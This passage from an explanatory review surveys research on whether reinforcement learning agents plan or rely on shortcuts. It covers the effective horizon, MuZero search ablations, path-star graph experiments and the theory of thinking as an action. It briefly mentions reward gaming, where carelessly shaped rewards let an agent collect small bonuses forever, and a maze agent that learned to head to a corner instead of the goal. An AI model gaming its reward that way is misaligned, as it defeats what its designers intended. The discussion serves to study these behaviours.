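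There is no general limit on how far ahead an agent may need to plan. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for an episode of any length $T$, there is a task in which every planning depth below $T$ gives the wrong first move. Their proof uses the same kind of trap, with a reward of 3/4 available at once and a reward of 1 after a single correct sequence of actions. The view that tasks don't require planning is therefore a claim about the tasks researchers happen to use, and can't be true of tasks in general.

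### How far ahead an agent must look

A learning agent doesn't start with exact Q-values. It has to estimate them by trying things. To study how much experience this takes, Laidlaw and colleagues designed a simple algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy. For the first move of an episode, GORP does the following:

1. It lists every possible sequence of $k$ actions.
2. It tries each sequence $m$ times, playing randomly afterwards until the episode ends.
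3. It averages the total reward that followed each sequence.
4. It keeps the first action of the best sequence.

GORP then fixes that action and repeats the procedure for each later move. With $A$ actions and $T$ moves, it tries each of the $A^k$ sequences $m$ times per move, and every attempt takes $T$ steps. The total is $T^2 A^k m$ steps.

The effective horizon $H$ combines the depth of the lookahead and the number of attempts in one number:

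$$H = \min_k\,\left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of attempts that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy at depth $k$. With the best choice of $k$, GORP takes $T^2 A^H$ steps in total. $H$ is roughly the number of steps an agent needs to look ahead if it judges later play by random trials. The logarithm puts both parts in the same unit, since making $A$ times as many attempts takes as many steps as looking one step further ahead.

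In the worst case, an algorithm has to try about half of all $A^T$ action sequences, which soon becomes impossible as $T$ grows. In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken tries to cross a busy road. With three actions to choose from at each move, the worst case for the first 50 moves is more than $10^{25}$ steps. But the effective horizon is at most 8.1, so GORP needs at most about 18 million steps. PPO and DQN (Deep Q-Network, an algorithm that trains a network to estimate Q-values) each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

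In the 95 environments that PPO solved, the number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with estimates based on the effective horizon and 0.24 with worst-case estimates. In 86% of all 155 environments, the effective horizon with the best cut-off also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed. GORP is far simpler than DQN but found an optimal policy in fewer steps in more than half of the environments.

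The two parts of $H$ help explain the 24 environments where the one-step rule was optimal but PPO failed. A depth of 1 means that the random-play values would be good enough if the agent had them, but estimating them may still take a very large number of attempts. In an empty 5 × 5 MiniGrid room, the effective horizon is at most 1.6. A MiniGrid task with six rooms in a row also has a depth of 1, but its bound is 24.8 because random play hardly ever gets through all the doors. An agent that fails there needs to come across the goal more often rather than look further ahead.

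### Rewards for getting closer to the goal

Designers often deal with rare rewards by adding small ones along the way, which is called reward shaping. Careless shaping can backfire, because an agent may learn to collect the small rewards forever. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent the change in potential at every step:

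$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a step closer earns a bonus of 1 and a step away earns a bonus of -1. In the sum of bonuses over an episode, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. Every route from the start to the goal therefore earns the same total bonus, and the agent gains nothing by walking in circles.

A corridor example shows how this shortens the effective horizon. The goal is 10 squares to the right, the episode lasts 10 moves, and the agent can go left or right. If the first move is right, random play gets the other nine correct once in 512 attempts on average, so the agent needs about 355 attempts for an even chance of seeing the reward at least once. Every failed attempt scores zero, whether it ends one move short or goes the wrong way.

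With shaping, each attempt is scored by how far the agent got. Attempts that begin with a step to the right score 1 on average, and those that begin with a step to the left score −1. Individual scores vary by about 3 above or below these averages, so roughly 20 attempts per action are enough to tell which is better. The depth is 1 with or without shaping, but shaping reduces the number of attempts needed, which lowers the effective horizon.

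Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 reward-shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks, with potentials based on distance to the goal, doors opened and objects picked up. They compared the change in training time predicted by the effective horizon with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An alternative measure, which ignores rewards beyond a fixed window, had correlations of 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN. The effective horizon captures part of the effect of shaping, but the evidence for this is weaker than for its main predictions.

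In navigation, reward shaping often gives an agent information that it would otherwise have to get by planning. The blind agents that navigated simulated houses earned reward for any progress towards their goal. In open space, an agent can use this kind of reward to choose a direction without looking ahead. At a wall, the reward can mislead it, because the way round may begin with a step away from the goal.

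### When actions sometimes fail

A deterministic environment with a fixed start is a weak test because the agent can solve it by memorising one list of actions, without looking at the screen. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore added chance to the same 155 environments. At each step, there was a 25% probability that the environment would ignore the agent's new action and repeat the previous one. A fixed list of actions soon fails under these conditions, so the agent has to respond to its current state.

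In more than half of these environments, the one-step rule applied to random-play values still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. Many others needed a depth of only 2 to 5. As before, PPO was most likely to succeed where the required depth was low.

GORP needs to return to exactly the same state repeatedly, which is seldom possible when chance is involved, and it solved only 26 of the 155 environments. Its replacement, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), collects episodes of random play and trains a neural network to predict the total reward that followed each action. To look further ahead, it trains the network again to predict the immediate reward plus the best predicted value in the next state.

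| Algorithm | Environments solved, out of 155 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL never looked more than five steps ahead. It succeeded in 85% of the environments where PPO and DQN both succeeded, and failed in all of those where both failed. In six full-length Atari games, it scored higher than both in three and lower than both in two. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that PPO and DQN probably succeed for the same reasons as SQIRL. This is plausible, but the researchers tuned SQIRL separately for each environment, and two algorithms can succeed at the same tasks for different reasons.

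### What search adds to MuZero

The effective horizon measures what a task demands. Another way to test the view is to take an agent with a working planner and see what it loses when the planner is restricted. Hamrick and colleagues did this with MuZero, the agent that learns a model and searches with it. Their variants used search for different purposes in training, and the scores below are medians over eight tasks:

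| Search picks the moves in training | Search sets the learning targets | Search picks the moves after training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | One step only | No | 46.7% |
| No | Yes | No | 68.5% |
| Yes | One step only | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

During training, search gives the policy network better moves to copy, which mattered most in Sokoban, Go and a simulated running task. It also leads the agent into more useful situations to learn from, which mattered more in the other five tasks. The variant limited to one step of lookahead scored 46.7% (first row). It should have scored much more if one step were enough to learn these tasks, as the simplest version of the view holds.

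However, shallow search was usually enough. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the depth of the search in training and then tested the policy network on its own, the limit made little difference in most tasks. Deeper search helped in Sokoban, Go, Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, but even in Sokoban and Go, a depth of two steps was enough for reasonable performance. In Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pacman, deeper search made the agent worse. Go was the only task where it mattered whether the search weighed promising moves against untried ones deep in the tree as well as at the first move.

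Extra search after training rarely helped. When trained agents ran up to 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number, possibly because small errors in the model build up over many imagined steps. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no such errors, still produced a median gain of only about 2 points.

Planning is supposed to help most in unfamiliar situations, so Hamrick and colleagues also trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but beyond that scores fell sharply. With the real simulator, search helped somewhat more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes.

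Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular benchmarks may not fully test sophisticated reasoning, perhaps not even Sokoban, where agents without built-in search appear to learn to plan. Their results are compatible with this, but planning can also fail to help because the planner is poor. One experiment suggests the second explanation. The agent tried every first move in the real simulator and picked the one with the highest estimated value. In Sokoban, this did much worse than following the policy network alone. The value estimates were apparently unreliable for moves the agent seldom made, so any search that relied on them went wrong.

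The policy network must have learned something that the agent's value estimates don't contain, because a one-step rule applied to those estimates did much worse than the network. If the network were simply applying that rule, the two should have done about equally well.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that MuZero's model predicts rewards less accurately the more a policy differs from the ones that produced its training data. The model is therefore least reliable for the unfamiliar plans that could improve on what the agent already does. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its policy network steers the search towards familiar moves, but this also limits what the search can discover.

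Yet in the three tasks they studied, agents that searched did substantially better throughout training than their policy networks did alone. One of the tasks was Cart Pole, in which a simple reactive rule is enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. A gain from search therefore doesn't show that a task requires planning, since the policy network may not have finished learning. One explanation that He and colleagues offer for the small gains Hamrick and colleagues found is that search can add little once a policy network is nearly optimal.

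### Finding a policy and running it

The main objection to using the effective horizon as an explanation is that it measures how hard a good policy is to find, not what a trained network computes when it acts.

The bridge with three choices has depth 2, so an agent that relies on random-play values has to look ahead. But PPO still tries the bridge now and then early in training, and each visit makes it a little better at picking the right planks. Once it picks the right plank from each pair 60% of the time, the bridge is worth $10 \times 0.6^3 = 2.16$ to it, and the one-step rule applied to its own values selects the bridge. The finished policy consists of four learned responses, one at the start and one for each pair of planks, and involves no lookahead.

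How well the agent already plays also affects how much lookahead a task seems to need. In 82 of the environments, Laidlaw and colleagues also began PPO's training from policies that had learned from human players or from other levels. Better initial play changes the effective horizon, and they report that the effective horizon accurately predicted the resulting changes in training time.

An agent could do well on a benchmark with a short effective horizon without planning, but it might still plan. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent plans.

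The short episodes also limit the conclusion. To keep the number of states manageable, Laidlaw and colleagues cut episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, and in nearly all the Atari games the agent makes only two decisions per second. At that rate, a ten-step episode lasts five seconds, which leaves little room for long-term consequences. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the required depth rises from 1 for an episode of 20 steps to 40 for 70 steps and 105 for 200 steps. In Pong, it rises from 1 for 20 steps to 42 for 100 steps.

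These depths are for perfect play, which is a strict standard. With a depth of 1, GORP did better than both PPO and DQN in two of seven full-length Atari games, and better than one of them in three more. A large depth also doesn't mean that an agent has to plan, because longer episodes can make a task harder in other ways. In a 30-step version of Pong, GORP took over 80 million steps to find an optimal policy, while PPO and DQN took fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO and DQN learned how to hit the ball once and reused the skill in every round, whereas GORP learned each move separately.

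The Pong result shows the most serious gap in the argument. Each of the 155 environments is a single level with a fixed start, even those from Procgen, which was designed to test agents on unseen levels. Adding randomness changes which states the agent visits, but not the level. An agent can store a value for every square of a familiar maze, but it has no stored values for a new one, so the network has to work out from the picture which moves lead towards the goal.

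That calculation might itself be a form of planning. The network that filled in dead ends found the way through unfamiliar mazes by spreading information along the corridors, and a policy network could in principle compute its values in a similar way. The agent would then appear only to take the action with the highest value, even though computing that value involved planning. Alternatively, the policy network might estimate the values from something much simpler, such as the direction of the goal, and be right often enough to earn most of the reward.

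## The view that training finds a shortcut before it finds planning

An agent may fail to learn planning even where planning would earn more reward. Training improves a network through many small changes, and these may produce a simpler rule before they produce planning. A myopic shortcut is a rule that picks the next move without considering later ones, yet succeeds on most training tasks, such as heading in the general direction of the goal. On this view, once an agent has such a shortcut, planning would add too little reward for training to develop it.

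### Partial credit

A planner needs several parts that work together. In a maze, it needs a model that predicts where each move leads, a way to compare the outcomes, and a way to use that comparison to choose the next move. A network with only the model chooses no better than before, so its reward doesn't rise, and the reward doesn't strengthen the model or add the missing parts.

A network can learn a heuristic one piece at a time. In an invented example, heading for the goal might solve 60% of levels, turning along walls might raise this to 80%, and avoiding visible dead ends might raise it to 90%. Each piece brings extra reward as soon as the network learns it.

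Suppose the agent now plays 1,000 levels and its shortcut solves 900 of them. On those 900, the return matches the agent's estimate, so a training rule like the one Guez and colleagues used changes the network very little. Planning can increase the return only on the other 100 levels, unless it would also shorten the agent's routes on the 900.

The agent must also solve some of those 100 levels by luck before it can learn from success on them. If it gets lucky on one in 50, only two of the 1,000 episodes contain a success that the shortcut would have missed. As the agent settles on its shortcut, it tries other moves less often, so these successes become rarer. When one does occur, it rewards an extra rule for that kind of level as much as it rewards planning.

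### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Much of the evidence for this mechanism comes from networks that classify images. Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that happens to predict the right answer in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examined it across several fields of deep learning. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes a typical case, in which a network relies on the background of a picture and so classifies the same object differently in different surroundings. The maze agent that went to the corner instead of the cheese had learned a shortcut of this kind, but about where to go rather than how to get there.

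Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple features before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested an extreme case in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. The networks learned to use only the simple feature. They did no better than guessing when the researchers scrambled it, but still classified perfectly when the researchers scrambled the complex features instead.

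Gradient starvation explains why a network may not learn the complex features later. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Training changes a network's weights in proportion to a gradient, and examples that the network already classifies correctly contribute little to it. With a standard loss for two classes, an example contributes in proportion to

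$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the network favours the correct answer. At $m = 0$ this is 0.5, and at $m = 5$ it is 0.007. Once a simple feature has raised $m$ to 5, an equally reliable complex feature gets only about one seventy-fifth of the push it would have had at the start.

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies did not change this.

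These experiments gave the network the correct answer to every example, which reinforcement learning does not do. Policy gradient, a family of reinforcement-learning methods, instead adjusts action probabilities according to reward. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that if a correct path earns 1 and any other path earns 0, the basic policy gradient method has the same loss as supervised training on the correct paths the model has just produced.

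Gradient starvation can therefore carry over to reinforcement learning, where it may be worse because an agent has to find the right answers itself, while a supervised network keeps receiving them for the examples it gets wrong. But exploration can turn up solutions that no fixed set of examples contains. The equivalence is also inexact for agents that compare each return with an estimate, since they learn from failures too.

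### The path-star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small task in which a shortcut and a planning method are easy to tell apart. A path-star graph has a central start node and several arms of equal length, one of which ends at the goal. This one has two arms:

```
S → A → B → G
S → C → D → E
```

A language model receives the connections between nodes in random order, followed by the start S and the goal G, and has to write out the path S, A, B, G. The node names and the order of the connections change in every example, so the model can't memorise the answer. It can find the path by working backwards from G. Only B leads to G, and only A leads to B, so the first step must be A.

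Language models usually learn by predicting the next token, a unit of text that here stands for one node. During training, the model receives the correct earlier tokens as it predicts each new one. To predict B, it already has A, so it only needs to find the connection that begins with A. The same rule gives G from B and fails only at S, where two connections begin.

Suppose the model starts by guessing among all seven nodes. Its loss over A, B and G is then $3 \log 7 = 5.84$. Following connections predicts B and G perfectly and narrows the first step to A or C, which leaves a loss of $\log 2 = 0.69$. This shortcut removes 88% of the loss without looking ahead, and the only remaining signal comes from the choice between A and C.

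Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs each, including transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step, nearly all the models followed the arm from that neighbour to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

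The first step is hard to learn because getting one operation of the backward method wrong leaves the model at an arbitrary node, where its answer is no better than a guess. If the method has four operations and each has ten candidates, only one of the 10,000 combinations reliably gives the right answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under their assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first step alone grows exponentially with the number of operations.

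The researchers also changed the training to test this explanation. When the model had to write the path from the goal back to the start, every step had only one possible answer, and even small models trained from scratch learned the task. When the researchers instead hid the correct earlier nodes during training, some models learned the easier graphs, learning the nodes near the goal first and working back towards the start.

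### Lost pressure or missing partial credit

The explanation has two parts. First, learning the shortcut uses up most of the training signal. Second, the remaining signal does not reward a partly learned planning method. Later experiments support the second part more strongly.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) first confirmed that a small transformer fails under standard training, even on graphs with nine nodes. Several minor changes made the task learnable on small graphs. One was to randomly hide or replace some of the earlier nodes. If A is hidden, the model can predict B by taking one step back from G, which is also part of finding A. Frydenlund concludes that the model needs such smaller subtasks, and that preventing the shortcut is unnecessary.

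In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to predict only the next node stayed at 50% accuracy on graphs with two arms. Models trained to predict the next two nodes reached 100% with half a million examples. The researchers then removed the shortcut of following connections by using trees that branch at every step before the goal. The next-node models began to learn, so the shortcut had been part of the problem, but models that predicted several nodes at once still did better in most settings.

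In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary left-to-right models can learn the task with enough data, but the amount they need rises steeply with the size of the graph. Diffusion models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, needed far less data and filled in the path from the goal backwards. When both kinds of model had to give only the first step, they needed about the same amount of data, so the diffusion models' advantage came from being able to solve the easy steps first.

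The clearest evidence comes from Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*. They asked models only for the first node, so a model got no credit for following the rest of the arm. Each model trained on arms of one length and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Models usually learned first to name any neighbour of the start, which is right half the time when there are two arms. They then either learned the full method or memorised the training graphs.

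A small transformer trained from scratch learned a method for looking ahead up to three steps, and extra layers did not help. The large language models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training. Large models trained on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet models trained on five-step problems could solve problems with up to eight steps.

These models could carry out the longer method, but training on the longer problems alone did not lead them to it. Naming any neighbour still left at least half the answers wrong, so a loss of pressure to improve cannot explain the failure. The models lacked a signal that rewarded part of the method. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward steps, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

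Easier problems can also supply the missing signal. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) found that small transformers learn to search graphs if the training examples are well chosen. According to Xu and colleagues, mixing short and long problems in this way produced models that look at least 15 steps ahead. But Saparov and colleagues also found that learning becomes harder on larger graphs, and that using larger models doesn't solve this.

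### Learning paths from reward

All these models learned from correct answers. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a related task with reinforcement learning in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The model sees two separate chains of nodes and a starting node, and has to name the last node of the chain that contains the starting node. It can write down other nodes before answering, but only the final answer earns reward.

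Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a simple transformer learns to walk along the chain node by node if enough of the training problems start near the end. Training time then grows only polynomially with the length of the chain. If every problem starts far from the end, the model stays almost unchanged for an exponentially long time. The proof assumes the model already has a slight bias towards stepping forwards, so its initial abilities matter too.

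The researchers also trained two language models on arithmetic problems that require chains of calculations, and tested them on the hardest ones:

| Training problems | Accuracy of general language model | Accuracy of model pre-trained on easier problems of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hardest | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All difficulties, including the hardest | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| All difficulties up to a lower limit | 91.6% | 78.7% |

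Training on a mixture without the hardest problems worked much better than training on the hardest problems alone. However, the proof covers chains without junctions, where the model only has to follow the next connection at each node. The same rule serves as a shortcut on the path-star graph. Reward can thus teach a model to join simple steps into a long computation, but the proof doesn't cover choosing between branches.

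In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study an agent that moves through a tree it can't see and earns reward only for reaching a hidden goal. On trees one level deep, the agent learns to back out of a dead end and avoid repeating a move. On trees two levels deep, it learns to leave a branch once it has tried everything there. The researchers prove that the resulting policy also works on deeper trees.

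Under this policy, the agent searches systematically by walking, but it doesn't work out where a branch leads before entering it, so it doesn't plan. The result still shows that reward alone can produce a method with several parts, provided that easier tasks reward the parts in order.

Wang and colleagues studied a fixed graph whose connections the model has to learn. Their analysis assumes that the model chooses the next node from the current node and the target alone. In one version, it learns by Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action, and also receives a penalty for every impossible step. The score for moving from node $j$ to node $k$ on the way to target $i$ then settles at

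$$A_{jk} + R_{ik} - 1.$$

Here $A_{jk}$ is 1 if a connection leads from $j$ to $k$, and $R_{ik}$ is 1 if the target can be reached from $k$; each is 0 otherwise. A move scores 1 only if it is possible and keeps the target within reach. The model is looking up stored facts about one graph, much as an agent looks up cached values in a familiar maze, although Wang and colleagues call this planning. When Q-learning was rewarded only for a complete correct path, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

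Policy gradient did learn from that reward, and its accuracy on new pairs of nodes improved, while the accuracy of continued supervised training fell. But the model produced fewer and fewer different paths until it gave only one for each pair, and further training then lowered its accuracy on new pairs. This supports the concern that an agent that settles on one way of reaching its goals stops producing the experience it would need to learn a better one.

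### Whether simplicity favours planning

A preference for simple solutions could also be a reason to expect planning. A reactive policy for thousands of different levels may need many special rules, whereas a search procedure can be short. It predicts the result of each move, repeats from there, and chooses the best outcome. If the levels vary enough, the search procedure is the simpler solution.

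Some of the theory points this way. In the chain task of Ran-Milo and colleagues, a model can earn almost full reward by wandering back and forth until it reaches the right end, but training favoured walking there directly. In a version of the arithmetic task with a single chain of calculations, 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained language model followed the efficient step-by-step method.

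The reply is that a method with a short description can still be hard to reach through small improvements. Tracing a path backwards is one operation repeated, and eight repetitions take barely longer to describe than five. Yet the models of Xu and colleagues learned the method from five-step problems and not from eight-step ones. "Simple" is also a vague term. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work on simplicity bias lacked a general definition of a feature, and they give one only for a small class of networks.

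The argument from simplicity is stronger for recurrent networks such as DRC than for standard transformers. A recurrent network can learn an operation once and repeat it, while a standard transformer has separate weights in each layer and may have to learn the same operation several times. Lack of capacity is not the main obstacle for transformers, though. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with $k \ge 3$ layers can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead while searching a graph, or 33 steps with eight layers.

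A model doesn't always keep relying on an early shortcut. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to predict which nodes of a graph are connected. A model can do this by tracing connections, or by the shortcut of predicting that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. In a simplified transformer with $L$ layers, tracing works over distances of up to $3^L$ steps, which is 9 for two layers.

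Tracing and the guessing rule both grow stronger early in training. If most training graphs are small enough for tracing to work, training penalizes the guessing rule for its mistakes on unconnected nodes, and the rule fades. If many are too large, tracing can't give the right answers and the guessing rule grows. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on all kinds of random graphs failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate chains. After training only on graphs small enough for it to trace, it could solve the two-chain graphs.

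These results come from supervised learning, but they suggest that to learn planning from reward, an agent would need some levels that are easy enough for a partly built planner to solve but on which the shortcut fails. If heading for the goal solves every easy level, a planner earns no more reward on those levels than the shortcut does.

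## The view that planning costs time and training removes it

An agent may learn to plan and later stop planning. Planning takes time, which delays the agent's reward. If the agent can learn the answers planning would give, it can act on them at once and collect the same reward sooner. Researchers call it amortisation when a learned response replaces a computation that the agent used to make at each decision.

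Suppose tracing both routes in the two-route maze takes as long as one move. An agent that plans first, then takes the three-move route on the left gets $0.9^4 = 0.656$. That is better than the 0.590 for turning right, but worse than the 0.729 for turning left at once.

The argument is about how quickly a policy runs rather than how quickly an agent learns it. If it is right, an agent would plan early in training and then less and less as it amortised its planning, whereas an agent that settled on a shortcut would never have planned.

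### Thinking as an action

Hanna and Corrado (2025) put the argument into mathematical form in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* They extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a reinforcement-learning task by its states, actions, rewards and discount factor, to a thought MDP by adding thought states and thought actions. Ordinary actions can change the environment and earn reward, but a thought action changes only the agent's thought state, such as the notes a language model writes before it answers. Each thought action takes one step and earns no reward, so it delays the reward.

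A thought action may switch the agent from one way of behaving to another without predicting anything. Thinking in this sense is broader than planning, but it includes any planning that the agent chooses to spend steps on.

Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. Their proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

1. Suppose an optimal policy thinks in environment state $s$ while its thought state is $\tau$.
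2. Thinking earns no reward, so the policy must act eventually. Say it acts after $k$ thoughts, when its thought state is $\tilde\tau$.
3. Those thoughts push all later reward back by $k$ steps, so $v(s,\tau) = \gamma^k\, v(s,\tilde\tau)$.
4. The environment has not changed in the meantime. Another policy could therefore skip the thoughts and do at once what this one does after them.
5. The policy that skips the thoughts earns $v(s,\tilde\tau)$, which is more, so the policy that thinks was not optimal.

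With a discount factor of 0.9, three thoughts cost the agent 27% of the value.

The proof assumes that an agent can reach some positive reward from every state. It also assumes that no reward is negative, because otherwise an agent could keep thinking to put off a penalty. To simplify the analysis, Hanna and Corrado assume that a given thought in a given situation always leads to the same thought state. They also assume that a thought takes as long as a move and that the environment waits while the agent thinks.

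The strength of the pressure against thinking depends on the assumptions about time. If an agent can have ten thoughts in the time of one move, a suitable discount for each thought is $0.9^{1/10}$, so each thought reduces the value by about 1% instead of 10%. In a setting such as driving, where conditions keep changing while the agent thinks, a pause could reduce the value by much more.

### Why an agent would start thinking

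If the best policy never thinks, it is not obvious why training would produce thinking. Hanna and Corrado answer this with policy iteration, which alternates between computing the value of every state under the current policy and changing the policy to take the action that looks best given those values. Most model-free algorithms approximate this procedure.

Suppose a thought would change the thought state from $\tau$ to $\tau'$. Policy iteration chooses that thought over every ordinary action only if

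$$\gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') > \max_a q_\pi(s,\tau,a) \ge v_\pi(s,\tau).$$

Here $q_\pi$ is the Q-function of the current policy $\pi$, and $a$ is an ordinary action. The value on the left also comes from the current policy, so the agent must already behave better in thought state $\tau'$ than in $\tau$. With a discount factor of 0.9, it must do more than 11% better to make up for the delay. The same applies to a second thought, and the agent stops thinking when the next thought would not improve its behavior enough to make up for the added delay.

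The example is a row of ten squares with the goal at the right-hand end. The agent has two thought states. In its starting thought state it always walks left, away from the goal, and in the other it always walks right. One thought action switches between them. The discount factor is 0.9.

After one round of policy iteration, the agent has learned to switch its thought state before walking to the goal. After four rounds, it immediately walks right on squares near the goal but still thinks first on squares further away. After ten rounds, it immediately walks right on every square.

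The values explain this order. In the first round, a step to the right is worth nothing on most squares, because on the next square the old policy would turn back. Only beside the goal does a direct step already pay. Once the agent walks directly from that square, a direct step also pays on the square before it, and so on back along the row:

| Moves from the goal | Value of thinking, then walking | Value of walking at once | Round in which walking at once wins |
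|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 9 |

Thinking is useful here as long as the agent can behave well in some way that it can only reach by thinking. It can also help an agent find reward in the first place. Suppose an agent reaches the goal 1% of the time without thinking and 50% of the time after a certain thought. If it has that thought 10% of the time, thinking leads to success in 5% of attempts. Hanna and Corrado prove that under such conditions thinking lowers their upper bound on the effective horizon, the measure of how much lookahead and trial a task requires.

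Researchers tested the idea in a 5 × 5 grid. They first trained a network to imitate an agent that walked to the lower right corner after the signal A and to the upper left corner after the signal B. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it a new task, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. The network could output the letters itself, but this had no effect on the grid. It learned much faster than an otherwise identical network that could not output them. Networks without the earlier training never learned the task, with or without the letters. This fits the theory, because the letters are useful only to an agent that already has the skills they trigger.

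But the thinking did not disappear. The share of steps the agent spent on letters fell from about 30% to about 15% and stayed there. The trained agent output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second. The optimal policy would output neither letter. Two extra steps in an episode of about 14 make little difference, so the pressure to remove them was probably weak. The proof describes the optimal policy, and training may stop well short of it.

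Hanna and Corrado also asked eleven language models to add five four-digit numbers. Without intermediate steps, no model was right more than 7.2% of the time. With the partial sums written into the prompt, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. Hanna and Corrado conclude that these models are ready to learn thinking from reward. But they supplied the correct partial sums themselves, which left only one addition to do. The test shows that the models can use correct intermediate results, but not how often they would produce them.

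### Answers that a network cannot store

The proof treats the policy as a table large enough to hold every answer. Real networks have limited size, an objection that Hanna and Corrado raise themselves. They cite the "Big World Hypothesis" that an agent always has less capacity than it would need to learn every possible task. It will therefore meet tasks it has never seen or has forgotten, and thinking might let it adapt the skills it still has. If so, we would expect the agent to react in common situations and think in rare ones.

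A network can learn one rule that covers many situations, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each. The objection therefore depends on how well learned rules work in new situations. Where they work badly, planning can still be worth the time it takes.

The argument from time also applies only if thinking delays reward. A network that runs a fixed number of layers before every move takes equally long whether or not those layers compute a plan. DRC, which Guez and colleagues trained on Sokoban, is such a network, so it would save no time by giving up planning inside its normal computation. This is true even if training makes extra thinking steps less useful, as seems to happen on medium-difficulty Sokoban levels, where the planning effect fades. Hanna and Corrado make the same distinction, and their theory covers only thinking that the agent selects as an action.

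### Choosing between reacting and planning

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) built an agent whose planning takes time. A controller chooses between a reactive policy and a planner. Every move takes 1 unit of time. The reactive policy adds nothing to this, but planning $k$ moves adds $\alpha k$ units, with $\alpha$ normally set to 0.5. Ten reactive moves therefore take 10 units, and ten planned moves take 15. The ten-move plan saves time if the reactive policy would need more than 15 moves to get equally far.

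The planner searches an accurate model of the environment and can make short, medium or long plans, which the agent carries out to the end without rechecking them. The reactive policy was trained to copy the planner on only half of the layouts, so it often fails on the others. The controller takes as input the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own last choice, along with a short history of all three. It learns from reward, using PPO.

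The five environments are Box Push, a small version of Sokoban with three boxes; DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to get through a door; Fetch, where a robot arm reaches around obstacles; Maze; and Navigation, where the agent moves freely in a plane. The returns below are negative because they count the time spent on moving and planning:

| Environment | Agent that chooses | Always reacting | Best fixed plan length | Share of choices that were reactive |
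|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 (medium) | 44.4% |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 (medium) | 23.8% |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 (long) | 77.0% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 (long) | 51.1% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 (short) | 20.0% |

The agent that chooses did best everywhere, but its advantage over the best fixed planner varied a lot. The advantage was small in Navigation because the agent chose short plans 80% of the time. In Box Push, where a bad push can ruin the level, always making short plans scored −306.1, far worse than always reacting, because short plans take time but don't look far enough ahead to prevent mistakes.

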